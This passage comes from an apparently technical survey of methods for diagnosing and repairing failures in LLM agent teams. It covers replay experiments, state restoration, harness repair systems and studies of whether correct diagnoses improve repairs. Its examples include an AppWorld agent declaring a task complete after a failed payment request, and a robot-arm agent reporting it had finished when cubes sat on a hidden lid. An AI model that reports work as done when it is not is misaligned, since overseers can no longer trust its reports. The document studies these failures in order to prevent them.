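DoVer had its best result, 49.0%, with the same framework and dataset as the GSMPlus row. In Huang and colleagues' replays, 42.1% of the failures recovered with nothing changed, and corrections added only 7.3 points, which could be chance. The two studies used different models and different failed runs, so subtracting 42.1 from 49.0 would not give DoVer's effect. But the comparison makes it plausible that most of DoVer's recoveries on these maths problems would have happened without its changes.

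For Magentic-One on GAIA, unchanged replays rescued 2.7% of the failed runs, while DoVer rescued 17.6% and 27.5% on its two sets of GAIA tasks. Chance explains DoVer's rescues less well here, although the comparison is still between different models and runs.

Another possible explanation for the large effects on exam questions is that the corrections came from a stronger model than the ones the teams ran on, which were mostly GPT-4o or a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A correction could make a run succeed by supplying knowledge the team lacked, even if the original step was no worse than the rest of the team's work. One way to check would be to have the stronger model rewrite a sound step in the same run.

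Corrections can also disrupt successful runs. For MetaGPT, successful runs succeeded again in 98.0% of unchanged replays but in 91.7% of corrected ones. For Magentic-One, even unchanged replays of successful runs succeeded only 36.7% of the time.

### Restoring the run

All these comparisons depend on the replay starting from the same state the original run was in at that point. A saved conversation is rarely enough to restore that state. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When traces for DoVer because a system can't resume from agent messages alone. They had to run the tasks again and save each agent's state as it worked. For the accounts team, a checkpoint would need to include the reports, the tool's version and settings, any stored memories, and everything each agent had seen.

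A system can save this state as a snapshot. For coding agents, *RippleCP* (2026) saves files and the agent's history, but not running programs. It reports average times of 4.4 seconds to create a snapshot and 9.7 seconds to restore one, so speed need not prevent repeated tests. For agents that use graphical interfaces, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a fuller snapshot that includes the browser's memory. This method still closes network connections, and its checks can't prove that the restored state is complete.

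SymTrace rebuilds the state at the chosen step by restarting the agent team and intercepting every request to a model or tool. It returns the recorded answer if the request matches the one in the record, and stops the replay if it doesn't. From the chosen step onwards, requests go to the real models and tools again. This works only if the rest of the software behaves the same way each time and someone has reset any outside systems that the run changed.

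Outside systems can interfere with either approach. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay because there had been too many requests. Actions with lasting effects are more dangerous, because a replayed refund could pay the customer twice. To replay such actions safely, developers need an isolated copy of the system they affect. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

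### Controlling chance

The original failure may not recur even when the earlier steps are restored exactly. Every step that SymTrace rebuilt passed a content check, but replays from the labelled step reproduced the same failure only 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. In most cases SymTrace rebuilt only two or three steps, and all the later steps could turn out differently. The advantage over a full rerun grew from about 10 percentage points for these short histories to about 26 for histories of nine steps or more.

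Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose its most likely output, but doesn't remove all of this variation. Hosted services process requests in changing batches, and small rounding differences can alter the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, at a temperature of 1, and none of four comparable calls produced the same output, whereas all 34 calls to a server they controlled produced the same output. The hosted sample is tiny, but it shows why developers should measure reproducibility on the service they use.

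If developers can set a system's random seed, they can use the same seed for the changed and unchanged replays, as Li and colleagues did when they compared possible repairs. Otherwise, they need to run both the changed and unchanged replays several times. *RippleCP*, whose agents had no controllable seed, repeats unstable comparisons and keeps results that point in opposite directions. Discarding those results would make the effect look more certain than it is.

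### Checking that the restoration worked

A restored run needs a recorded check before anyone interprets its outcome. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, compares tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of stored data) with the record. The agent may act only after these checks pass.

A restored state can have the same fingerprint as the original and still be missing a part. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools failed at random. They used a fixed script as the agent to exclude variation from a language model. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with one another and with the original run as it continued.

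The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 states when 20% failed. The snapshot had left out the current position in the random number sequence, so every copy restarted the sequence from the same wrong place. Comparing the copies only with each other could not have exposed this mistake. Saving the position removed all the differences.

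The final grade was the same in every case because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so checking only the final grade would also have missed the problem. A language model might have reacted differently to an extra tool failure, but the experiment didn't measure that.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. They found no such measurement in DoVer, *Causal Agent Replay* or the other replay methods they reviewed. Without a certificate, comparing changed and unchanged replays is still fair if both start from the same restored state, but the result may apply to a slightly different situation from the one in which the agents failed.

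How strict the check should be depends on what happens next. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared two ways of controlling randomness:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Random generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and grade | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
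| Database changes and grade | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Grade only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most mismatches in the strictest test came from expiry times in printed login tokens. These made little difference to recorded code, but a live agent reads the printed text and might act on it. The looser tests can also miss real differences. In four cases, the text and grade matched but the databases did not.

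Two reconstructions of one run passed even the strictest test, although they held different login tokens. When Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out and then edited a playlist, the edit worked in one reconstruction, but the app rejected it in the other. They advise researchers to report exactly what they compared and when, and to save the state before the grader runs, because grading can interfere with later comparisons. Their study measures whether runs replay faithfully, but not how much an imperfect replay would distort a measured repair effect.

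### Cause, bypass and lasting repair

A well-controlled replay can show that changing a step rescued the run, but that step may only be a place to work around the fault. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would rescue the run, so both corrections receive full credit, although the mistake began at step 5.

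In the accounts run, having the reviewer reject $48,200 could make every replay succeed, so this change could score as well as restoring the missing label. But the trace would still show the tool first returning 48,200 without the label. Developers should therefore read successful replays as well as count them, to check whether the original error is still there. In the Chicago snow case, this check would have found an accepted answer with no weather records behind it.

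Replay also tests a change to one step of one run, whereas a self-repair changes a component that the system will use again. *CausalFlow* (2026), another method that changes single steps and reruns what follows, turns successful corrections into training examples for later models. Each example shows what would have worked in one situation, but the replay doesn't test whether the same correction would work in others.

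For the accounts team, a developer could replace the calculator's output with 48,200 × 1,000 and get a correct answer in all ten replays, compared with none in ten without the change. The estimated effect would be 1.0, the highest possible, even though the correction would do harm if it were applied to every run.

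## From a failed step to the component that should be edited

A step happens in a single run, so fixing a failed one means editing something stored, such as a prompt or a piece of code. In the accounts run, the calculator's step is wrong, but the edit belongs in the retrieval tool's code, which the trace doesn't show. A diagnosing model has to follow the figure back from the calculator to the retrieval tool's result, then find the code that produced it.

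A simple lookup table cannot map a failed step to the component that should be edited, because a step can depend on several stored components, and each component affects many other steps, most of them correct.

### Asking for the component directly

The quickest method is to have a model read the failed trace and name the setting to change. *Co-Harness* (2026) gives a model the trace and the harness configuration and has it fill in a form. The model picks one of six root causes, such as an ambiguous prompt, a missing skill or an error by the agent itself. It also gives the affected part of the harness, a severity, one sentence of evidence from the trace, and the configuration field to change, with its old and new values.

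The form has no place to explain how that field led to the failure. For the accounts run, a model could choose "ambiguous prompt", cite the calculator's step and add a line about units to the calculator's prompt. That would complete the form, but the tool would still drop headings.

*AECG* (2026) sets a stricter standard for blaming skills, the written procedures that agents load for particular kinds of task. Two judging models independently compare the text of each skill with the trace. They may blame a skill only if a specific clause matches something the agent did and that behaviour contributed to the failure. They must also consider other explanations, including that the agent had the skill but didn't follow it. This helps them avoid blaming sound instructions that an agent ignored. However, because they can cite only existing clauses, they can't blame a skill for a missing rule.

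### The structured trace in HarnessFix

HarnessFix, the repair system by Chen and colleagues, links the failed step to a component in stages. One language-model agent restructures the trace, and others diagnose the failure, write the edit and validate it.

In the restructured trace, each step keeps its full request and response. The agent adds the step's role, its status, and its external effect, such as a changed file or database record. It then links steps in two ways. A data-flow link connects a step that supplied information to a later step that used it, and quotes the matching passages. A control-flow link records why the harness moved from one step to the next, for example because a retry rule or a completion check applied.

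Implementation anchors connect this record to the harness. Each anchor gives a location, such as a prompt or a range of lines in a file. It also records whether the code there carried out the step, assembled its input or controlled what happened next, along with the evidence for that role.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from AppWorld in which an agent had to request a payment:

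- At step 3, the agent read the documentation for the payment function, which listed the other person's email address as a required field.
- At step 4, it sent a request with an amount and a description but no email address. The harness caught the resulting error and recorded the step as a success, although nothing in the app had changed.
- Step 5 also returned "success" with no external effect.
- At step 6, the agent declared the task complete. The harness accepted this because the previous status was "success".

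The visible mistake is at step 4, but HarnessFix identified the code that hid the error and the completion check that treated "success" as progress. A hasty editor might have added a reminder about email addresses to the prompt instead. HarnessFix's repair specification calls for exposing such errors and requiring evidence of a real change, such as a payment-request record, before the agent can finish.

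This edit would also help with other functions and other missing fields. It doesn't stop the model from omitting the email address, but it gives the model a chance to detect the omission and try again. The choice of edit therefore depends on whether a fault is defined as the decisive error, which is probably the incomplete request, or as the last chance to recover, which seems to be the completion check.

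For the accounts team, a data-flow link would trace the calculator's 48,200 back to the tool's result, and an anchor would connect that result to the instruction in the tool's code that drops headings.

### Seven layers and their repairs

HarnessFix assigns each diagnosis to one or more of seven harness layers, using a taxonomy from the survey *Agent Harness Engineering*. Each layer has its own list of repair operators, which are types of change the editor may make.

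| Layer | Typical flaw | Examples of repair operators |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | State leaks out of its intended environment | Take and restore snapshots; isolate files and networks |
| Tool interface | The tool barely checks its arguments, or its errors are unhelpful | Validate arguments; rewrite error messages |
| Context and memory | Important evidence is missing or out of date | Preserve relevant evidence; change how summaries work |
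| Lifecycle and orchestration | The agent repeats itself or finishes too early | Limit retries; require a check before finishing |
| Observability | The trace omits errors or changes of state | Log tool calls, errors and changes of state |
| Verification | Checks miss an invalid result | Compare the expected and actual state |
| Governance and security | Permissions are too weak for risky actions | Require approval; restrict credentials |

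A flaw can involve several layers. The AppWorld case involves lifecycle, verification and observability. The accounts tool's missing heading could count as a flaw in the tool interface or in context and memory.

Chen and colleagues drew the operators from a study of 30 popular open-source agent projects. They collected about 57,780 development records, including reported issues, code changes and release notes, and used a language model to classify them, with human checks. About 45.3% of the records (26,174) concerned the harness. Flaws appeared in all seven layers, most often in lifecycle, tooling and observability, and 29 of the 30 projects had flaws related to these.

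These findings are a good reason to look beyond prompts, but they don't mean the harness causes 45% of agent failures. One flaw can produce an issue, a proposed change and several code revisions, each counted separately. A project's repository also usually contains the harness but not the underlying model, so the model's weaknesses probably leave fewer records there.

### Merging diagnoses

The diagnosing agent starts from the failed outcome and follows the links backwards to collect suspicious steps. It decides whether each step created the bad information, passed it on, or failed to expose or check it. It then selects the responsible steps and assigns the failure to their layers.

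One failed run may be an accident, so HarnessFix compares diagnoses from different tasks before editing anything. It merges those that share a layer, a root cause and similar evidence into one flaw record. For the accounts team, several wrong revenue figures from different reports would become one record about missing headings. An editor given only one of those failures might write a rule that works for only one company.

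Repeated runs can also help separate a flaw in the harness from a limit of the model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) attributes a failure to the harness if the model finds the right fix, or solves the task on at least one retry, but the run fails for a mechanical reason, such as an editing tool rejecting the format of the model's patch. If the tools work and the context stays intact, yet every attempt fails on the subject matter, it attributes the failure to the model and leaves the harness unchanged.

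The rule works best for faults that leave a visible sign. It would miss the fault in the accounts tool, because every call succeeds, every result reaches the calculator intact, and every attempt gives the same wrong revenue. Applied literally, the rule would attribute this fault to the model.

### Restricting and testing the edit

Once HarnessFix has a flaw record, its repair agent looks up the operators for the affected layers and discards those that don't fit the root cause. It chooses one operator as the main repair and can add others to support it. It then writes a specification that lists the files the edit may change, the files it must not change, and the behaviour required afterwards. In the AppWorld case, the edit was allowed to change the agent's core file and the code that records results, but not the task data, test labels or public interfaces.

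A validation agent first checks that the edit stays within the specification and that the code is sound. It then runs the changed harness on separate validation tasks. It keeps the edit only if the target flaw becomes less common and the number of regressions stays within a limit. HarnessFix also stores each rejected edit with the reason, so that later rounds don't propose it again.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) also has the editing agent write down, before validation begins, which tasks should improve, which successful tasks the edit might break, and how to confirm that the edit took effect during the run. Suppose the accounts team answers correctly after an edit to a routine that never ran. The edit can't explain the success, so the success doesn't support the diagnosis behind the edit.

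### What the HarnessFix results show

Chen and colleagues tested HarnessFix on GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, AppWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, a set of command-line tasks. With GPT-5 mini, it raised the success rate by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points, which the paper writes with a percent sign. The relative gains were about 17% on AppWorld, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, 42% on GAIA and 50% on Terminal-Bench.

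The table gives the success rates for the full system and for versions with one part removed or weakened. The last column is the average gain over the original harness, in points.

| Version | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% | – |
| Edits to prompts only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% | 3.0 |
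| No structured diagnosis | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% | 4.7 |
| No repair operators | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% | 3.3 |
| No validation of results | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% | 7.5 |
| Full HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% | 11.4 |

Without structured diagnosis, the average gain falls from 11.4 points to 4.7. It falls further, to 3.3, when the diagnosis stays but the editor can change the harness freely. A good diagnosis therefore did little in this system unless the edit was also restricted. Removing the validation stage had a smaller effect than either change, but still lowered the gain by about four points.

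The three losses add up to about 19 points, well over the full gain, so they can't be separate shares of it. The parts depend on one another. For instance, the diagnosis selects the repair operators, so removing it also makes the operators less useful.

The version without structured diagnosis still gave the editor summaries of the failed runs, and a capable model could have worked out some causes from those. It also didn't merge repeated failures. The comparison therefore measures how much HarnessFix's whole diagnostic stage improves on informal reading. No version gave the editor a deliberately wrong component, so the comparison doesn't show how much better a correct diagnosis is than a wrong one.

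The prompt-only version shows most directly why the component matters. It still had a diagnosis but could change only prompts, and it gained one point or less on AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. An accounts team with the same restriction could tell the calculator to distrust bare numbers, but it couldn't recover the heading that the tool had dropped.

Some differences are too small to interpret. Terminal-Bench had 34 held-out tasks, and each score averages three runs, so a one-point difference is about one success in 102 attempts.

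Meta-Harness rewrites harness code using earlier versions, their scores and their traces, without HarnessFix's explicit diagnosis. From the same starting points, it still gained an average of 8.1 points, but it used 64% to 101% more tokens than HarnessFix. In these tests, diagnosis may have helped as much by reducing the tokens needed for the search as by improving the final harness.

To measure how often the diagnosing agent traces a failure to the right component, three annotators labelled 80 failed runs with the faulty step, the part of the harness behind it, and the right type of repair. The agent found the right part of the harness in 50.0% of cases from raw traces, 65.0% with data-flow links, 72.5% with control-flow links as well, and 81.3% with the complete structured trace. With the complete trace, it found the right step only slightly more often, in 85.0% of cases, so once it had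 the right step, it apparently seldom had trouble finding the right file or prompt. At least two of the four starting harnesses were deliberately simple, so this may be harder in a large system.

A repair made for one model helped other models, but less than repairs made specifically for them. When Chen and colleagues gave the GAIA harness repaired for GPT-5 mini to four other models, success rates rose by 5.5 to 9.5 points. Repairing the harness separately for each of those models had raised success rates by 14.5 to 17.7 points. Some edits probably fixed defects that affected every model, while others compensated for behavior specific to one model.

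### Stating what each part should produce

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach. Its system, FlowFixer, repairs workflows built from connected blocks on the platforms Dify, Coze and n8n. Each block, or node, has its own settings and does one job, such as calling a language model or searching documents. Finding the faulty node therefore identifies the faulty component, and the remaining problem is to find out what is wrong with it.

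FlowFixer has a language model write down what each node should have done, in the form of assertions that a program can check. It does this from the node's context, its inputs and outputs, its connections and the goal of the task. The assertions cover three kinds of requirement:

- Existence: for example, a travel itinerary must not be empty.
- Order: the itinerary node must run after the node that gathers travel information.
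- Cause and meaning: the itinerary must fit the user's budget and dates.

The system compares each assertion with the recorded run and gives every node a suspicion score. The score is higher for nodes that violated a larger share of assertions and for nodes that come early in the workflow, since early errors can affect more of what follows. A model then classifies the fault as one of sixteen root causes, such as a poor prompt or missing input checks. Each root cause has a matching repair strategy, which limits what the editor may try. The edits insert, remove, replace, append or swap parts of the workflow.

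One workflow planned a summer trip to Iceland but suggested activities unsuitable for summer and left out hotels. The node that split the request into subtasks had violated the assertions about dates and accommodation. FlowFixer diagnosed a poor prompt in that node and rewrote its instructions, although the bad suggestions appeared only in the final output.

Assertions could suit the accounts team because they can catch missing information. A model might write an assertion that every financial figure from the retrieval tool must include a unit. The figure 48,200, which has no unit, would violate this assertion at the retrieval tool, before the calculator used it. The method fails if the model doesn't write an assertion that requires units.

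FlowFixer can also add a component that never appeared in the trace. One question-answering workflow crashed on badly formatted input because nothing checked the input first. FlowFixer inserted a checking node but left the next node connected to the old starting point. A review before the test run caught the mistake, and the second attempt connected the nodes correctly. Across the experiments, 99.7% of the repairs this review rejected failed when the researchers ran them, and the review caught 84.6% of all failing repairs.

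On 443 workflow failures, FlowFixer repaired 71.3%, compared with 59.4% for ReCreate, the best of the other repair methods. It identified the right node in 84.4% of cases. The published root-cause accuracy is 87.9%, but this counts only cases where the node was already right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all failures with both answers right:

0.844 × 0.879 = 0.742

Finding the faulty component is of limited use without also finding what to change inside it. Removing the list of root causes barely affected the search for the node, which was still right in 80.2% of cases, but root-cause accuracy fell to 54.4% and successful repairs to 53.5%.

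In that weaker version, both answers were right in only about 44% of cases, so roughly one workflow in ten passed without a fully correct diagnosis. Some of these may have received a better diagnosis on a later attempt, and others may have passed by luck or through a workaround. Ma and colleagues accepted a repair if the changed workflow ran successfully on the original test inputs, and they don't report rerunning the unchanged workflows for comparison.

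### Keeping several suspects

A system can also consider several possible causes and run experiments to choose between them. *EvoGen-Harness* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) does this for image generation. If a user asks for three ducks and the picture shows two, the harness may have misread the number, chosen an unsuitable tool, followed a bad procedure or relied on a misleading memory. The image model may also have produced a bad sample by chance.

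A language model scores five parts of the harness, as well as the option of changing nothing, using evidence from several images generated for the same request. The system keeps the highest-scoring parts and proposes edits to each of them. To test an edit δ, it generates K pairs of images, one with the current harness H and one with the edited harness H ⊕ δ. Both images in a pair use the same source of randomness ωₖ. If Q is the quality score for request x, the effect of the edit is

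ΔQ(δ) = (1/K) Σₖ [Q(x; H ⊕ δ, ωₖ) − Q(x; H, ωₖ)]

This is the same idea as a placebo replay, but it changes a stored component instead of a single step. After accepting an edit, the system diagnoses the remaining failures again, since the next fault may be somewhere else.

When the researchers changed one part of an image system at a time, recall for the responsible part was between 87.9% and 91.4%. These were planted single faults, so accuracy could be lower on natural failures in an agent team. The approach is still attractive for such teams because an uncertain diagnosis only has to put the right component on a shortlist.

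### Sorting failures in a live service

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that also has to decide whether the model itself is at fault. The system handles customer service for a food-delivery company in seven regions, and its operators are replacing GPT-5.4 with their own 31-billion-parameter model, which learns from its mistakes in live conversations. If a broken tool caused a mistake, training on that mistake could teach the model to work around the tool, and this habit might do harm once the tool works again.

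CARE first has an inspection process confirm that a conversation really went wrong. It then sends each confirmed failure along one of these routes:

| Cause | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It repeats the error with the same context and working tools | The case becomes training material |
| Written procedure or prompt | The instructions are wrong, unclear or inconsistent | Someone revises them |
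| Tool, harness or router | A format, call or route doesn't match | Engineers repair the software |
| Judge | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | The team recalibrates the judge and discards the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Operators restore the service, and nobody counts it as a quality failure |

When a conversation contains several mistakes, the earliest one determines where the case goes. If a tool returned bad data and the model later made an error, the case goes to the tool's owners, because the model was working from a corrupted state. In the accounts run, this rule would send the failure to the retrieval tool and keep the calculator's answer out of the training data.

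Where feasible, CARE replays a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately, because a change made shortly before the failure may not have caused it. Suppose the accounts team revises the calculator's prompt on Monday and revenue errors increase on Tuesday. Users might also have started asking about a company that reports in thousands, which could explain the errors. If the failures continued in replays with the old prompt, Monday's change would be an unlikely cause. When replays can't isolate a cause, CARE keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes.

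One of its real cases shows why this is difficult. A customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and named the merchant. The agent reported on an older order from a different merchant. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction, but the next order card still showed the old order. The lookup tool had returned the old order each time, so both the tool and the model could have been at fault. A replay in which the tool returned the right order, or none, could show whether the model would have handled the request properly. Jiang and colleagues use the case to illustrate inspection and do not report which route the case took.

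CARE uses an external frontier model to attribute the failures of the model it is training, to avoid the risk that a model diagnosing itself would reinforce its own errors. The people who own the procedures, tools and other software repair those components, and a person approves each new version of the model. CARE is therefore evidence for sorting failures before acting on them, but not for a system that repairs its own harness unaided.

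Over five rounds of training, the share of test conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from about 36 to 11 of 559 cases. The share for GPT-5.4 was 4.60%. User satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it, although the final difference was not statistically significant.

We don't know how much attribution contributed to these gains, because each round also added new training data and engineers changed the harness between versions. The experiments that remove or replace parts of CARE don't settle this, since they only compare ways of training on failures that were already chosen. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the attributions were right, and they acknowledge that attribution errors carry over into training. A direct test would train one copy of the model on all confirmed failures and another only on those attributed to the model,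 then compare the two after engineers had repaired the tools.

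## How much a correct diagnosis helps repair

Researchers could measure the value of a diagnosis by giving an editor the same failures with a correct diagnosis, a wrong one and none, then counting the successful repairs. HarnessFix's ablations removed the diagnosis but never supplied a wrong one. Some experiments test the feedback that self-editing agents receive, but most of the evidence comes from cloud services, question-answering systems and robots. The agents in those studies repair a service, an answer or a physical task rather than making lasting edits to their own team, so the figures are only a rough guide to how self-editing teams would do.

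### Repair rates after correct and wrong diagnoses

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested agents on 90 problems in live cloud applications, such as a wrong network port or a disk with intermittent read errors. The agent submitted a written diagnosis, then tried to restore the service without learning whether the diagnosis was right. A language model graded the diagnosis against the true cause using nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. Programs then checked whether the live system had recovered. Each agent attempted every problem three times with unrelated disturbances in the background and three times without them.

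The table shows how often the agents restored the service.

| Agent and model | Quiet, correct diagnosis | Quiet, wrong diagnosis | Noisy, correct diagnosis | Noisy, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 77% | 44% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 86% | 60% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 78% | 39% |

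After a correct diagnosis, repairs worked 68% to 89% of the time. After a wrong one, the success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower, but every agent except the one using Kimi still succeeded in at least a third of its runs.

Clark and colleagues found two common ways for an agent to succeed after a wrong diagnosis. One is to recognise a symptom and apply a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. In some problems, for example, a bad setting and a hidden limit on computing resources together kept a service overloaded. Agents almost never found the limit, but they sometimes restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs.

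An agent that starts with a wrong diagnosis can also notice that the failure persists, form a new hypothesis and try again. In the quiet system, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. The benchmark grades only the diagnosis submitted before the repair begins, so an agent that finds the true cause on its third attempt still counts as having diagnosed it wrongly. Repair success rates after wrong diagnoses therefore overstate how often agents can repair a fault they never understand.

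*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A small model reads each failed run, finds the earliest bad step and assigns one of four error types. The error type determines the repair. For a format error, the system rewords the answer. For a reasoning error, it reasons again from the same documents. A retriever error means a sensible query missed the evidence, so the system rewrites the query. A search error means faulty reasoning produced a bad query, so the system makes a new plan.

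| Error type | Share diagnosed correctly | Repaired after correct diagnosis | Repaired after wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 94.9% | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning | 70.7% | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Retriever | 89.1% | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Search | 62.0% | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| All | 81.3% | 22.1% | 10.5% |

A diagnosis counts as correct here if it matches the label from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The small model learned from those labels, so the two models may share mistakes. The large gap for format errors is also uncertain, since the small model misdiagnosed only 19 of them.

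### Easy failures are easier to diagnose and to repair

Neither comparison shows how much the diagnosis itself contributed, because the failures that agents diagnose correctly may be the easier ones. Suppose the accounts team has 100 easy failures and 100 hard ones. The diagnosing model is right about 90 of the easy failures and 30 of the hard ones. The editor ignores the diagnosis and repairs 90% of the easy failures and 30% of the hard ones. The repair rates are then

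- after a correct diagnosis: (0.9 × 90 + 0.3 × 30) / 120 = 75%
- after a wrong diagnosis: (0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 70) / 80 = 37.5%

The gap of 37.5 points is as large as many of those in SREGym, although the diagnosis had no effect on any repair.

*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested six fault localization methods, then measured how often a code-repair agent fixed the same bugs without seeing the methods' output. In one test on Java programs, the agent fixed 79.2% of the bugs whose location the method had ranked first and 63.0% of those the method had missed. The agent fixed the located bugs more often in all 18 combinations of method and model.

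SREGym shows some signs of the same pattern. In the quiet system, Codex diagnosed 76.5% of the problems taken from older benchmarks and repaired 66.7%. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, it diagnosed 25.6% and repaired 41.0%. Claude Code's diagnoses also got much worse on the new kinds, but its repair rate rose slightly, from 71.6% to 74.4%. On those 13 problems, it made a successful repair in 11 of 15 runs (73%) after a correct diagnosis and 18 of 24 (75%) after a wrong one.

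Clark and colleagues divide their problems into three groups by how new they are. Comparing correct and wrong diagnoses only within each group, a rough calculation from the published percentages still gives an average gap of 25 to 45 points in the quiet system, depending on the agent. The newness of a problem therefore explains little of the difference, but each group contains both easy and hard problems, so difficulty could still explain some of it.

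A similar correction applies to Doctor-RAG, where format errors were the easiest both to diagnose and to repair. If the correctly diagnosed failures had the same mix of error types as the misdiagnosed ones, the overall gap would shrink from about 12 points to 9. The remaining gap could still reflect differences in difficulty within each error type.

### Changing the diagnosis for the same failure

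Jiao and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They took the 587 misdiagnosed failures, replaced each wrong label with the one from Qwen3.5-Plus, and repeated the repair with everything else unchanged. The repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%, a gain of only 2.6 percentage points.

One reason for the small gain is that many of the wrong labels led to nearly the same repair as the correct labels would have. In 364 of the 587 cases, the model confused retriever errors with search errors, and both repairs involve searching again. The gains for these two types were 2.2 and 1.1 points. The gain was 5.7 points for reasoning errors, where the correct label leads to a quite different repair.

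The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives two starting repair rates for what should be the same misdiagnosed failures. The rate is 10.5% in the earlier comparison but 17.2% at the start of the experiment, and Jiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 10.5% is correct, the gain would be about 9 points.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. In its benchmark, language models control a simulated robot arm in tasks that contain hidden traps. In one task, the agent has to sort coloured cubes into two boxes, but a nearly invisible lid covers one of the boxes. Cubes dropped over that box stay on the lid, yet the agent often reports that it has finished.

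The researchers collected each model's failed first attempts at eight tasks with hidden traps. They gave the record of each failure to a fresh agent, reset the scene and allowed one more attempt. They repeated this with four levels of information, each adding to the one before. The table shows how often the new attempt succeeded.

| Information about the failure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
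|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Also the measured error, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 25% | 50% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 61% | 71% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 58% | 86% |

Adding the cause raised success by 40 percentage points for Opus, 36 for Sonnet and 21 for Astra. Differences in difficulty can't explain these gains, because every level used the same failed attempts. The samples are small, with 15 failures for Opus, 18 for Sonnet and 14 for Astra, each tested twice.

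In one run of the cube task, an agent that knew only that the attempt had failed noticed that the arm stopped too early, blamed the wall of the box and kept shifting the cube sideways. Another agent learned that the cube was resting on a lid, but not what to do about it. This agent lowered the empty gripper to find the lid's height, pushed the lid off and completed the task.

A general instruction to be careful helped less than telling the agent the cause. On traps that were hard to see, Opus never succeeded without extra help. It succeeded 13% of the time when the researchers told it to verify every goal condition, and 88% when they told it the cause. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but these percentages would fit one and seven successes out of eight. The agent could check the cubes' positions and still be wrong, because from above, a cube on the lid looks like a cube in the box.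 Similarly, the accounts team's reviewer can check the arithmetic carefully without noticing that the heading is missing.

The experiment isolates the effect of a true explanation on an agent that has already failed without it. It doesn't show how much harm a false explanation would do, because no agent received one. The tasks also favour diagnosis, because Xie and colleagues built each one around a hidden cause and confirmed that a robot scripted with knowledge of that cause could complete it. Few failures of an agent team will have a single hidden cause that is enough to point to a repair. The agents also only had to succeed when they retried the same scene, whereas a lasting edit has to work on future tasks.

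### Knowing the location and knowing the cause

In code repair, researchers have varied the location given to the model. *PATCHEVAL* tests language models on real security flaws. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports that its three best models repaired an average of 46.3 flaws with no location, 54.3 with the precise lines and 42.7 with imprecise lines. A good location therefore added 8 repairs, and a poor one cost 3.6. If every hint were one of these two kinds, the hints would help on average when the share of good ones, a, satisfies

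54.3a + 42.7(1 − a) > 46.3

which is true when a is above about 31%. This assumes that good hints are as common for hard flaws as for easy ones. If they are more common for flaws that the model would have repaired anyway, the benefit is smaller.

Fault locations helped less in experiments by Shi and colleagues, whose agents could search the code themselves. Adding the output of a localization method changed the repair rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 points and lowered it in 17 of 18 combinations. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without help, the agents opened a file that needed changing in 89% to 99% of runs. Accurate locations reduced the tokens used for repair by up to 39.2%, but running the localization method often used more tokens than this saved.

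Explaining the cause seems to help more than giving the location. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), five code-repair agents received an account of how the fault led to the failure. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the share of successful repairs rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. The account helped even when it didn't point to the code the developer had changed. However, the researchers derived it from the developer's tests, which three of the agents never saw. Some of the gain may have come from information in the tests that a deployed team would not have.

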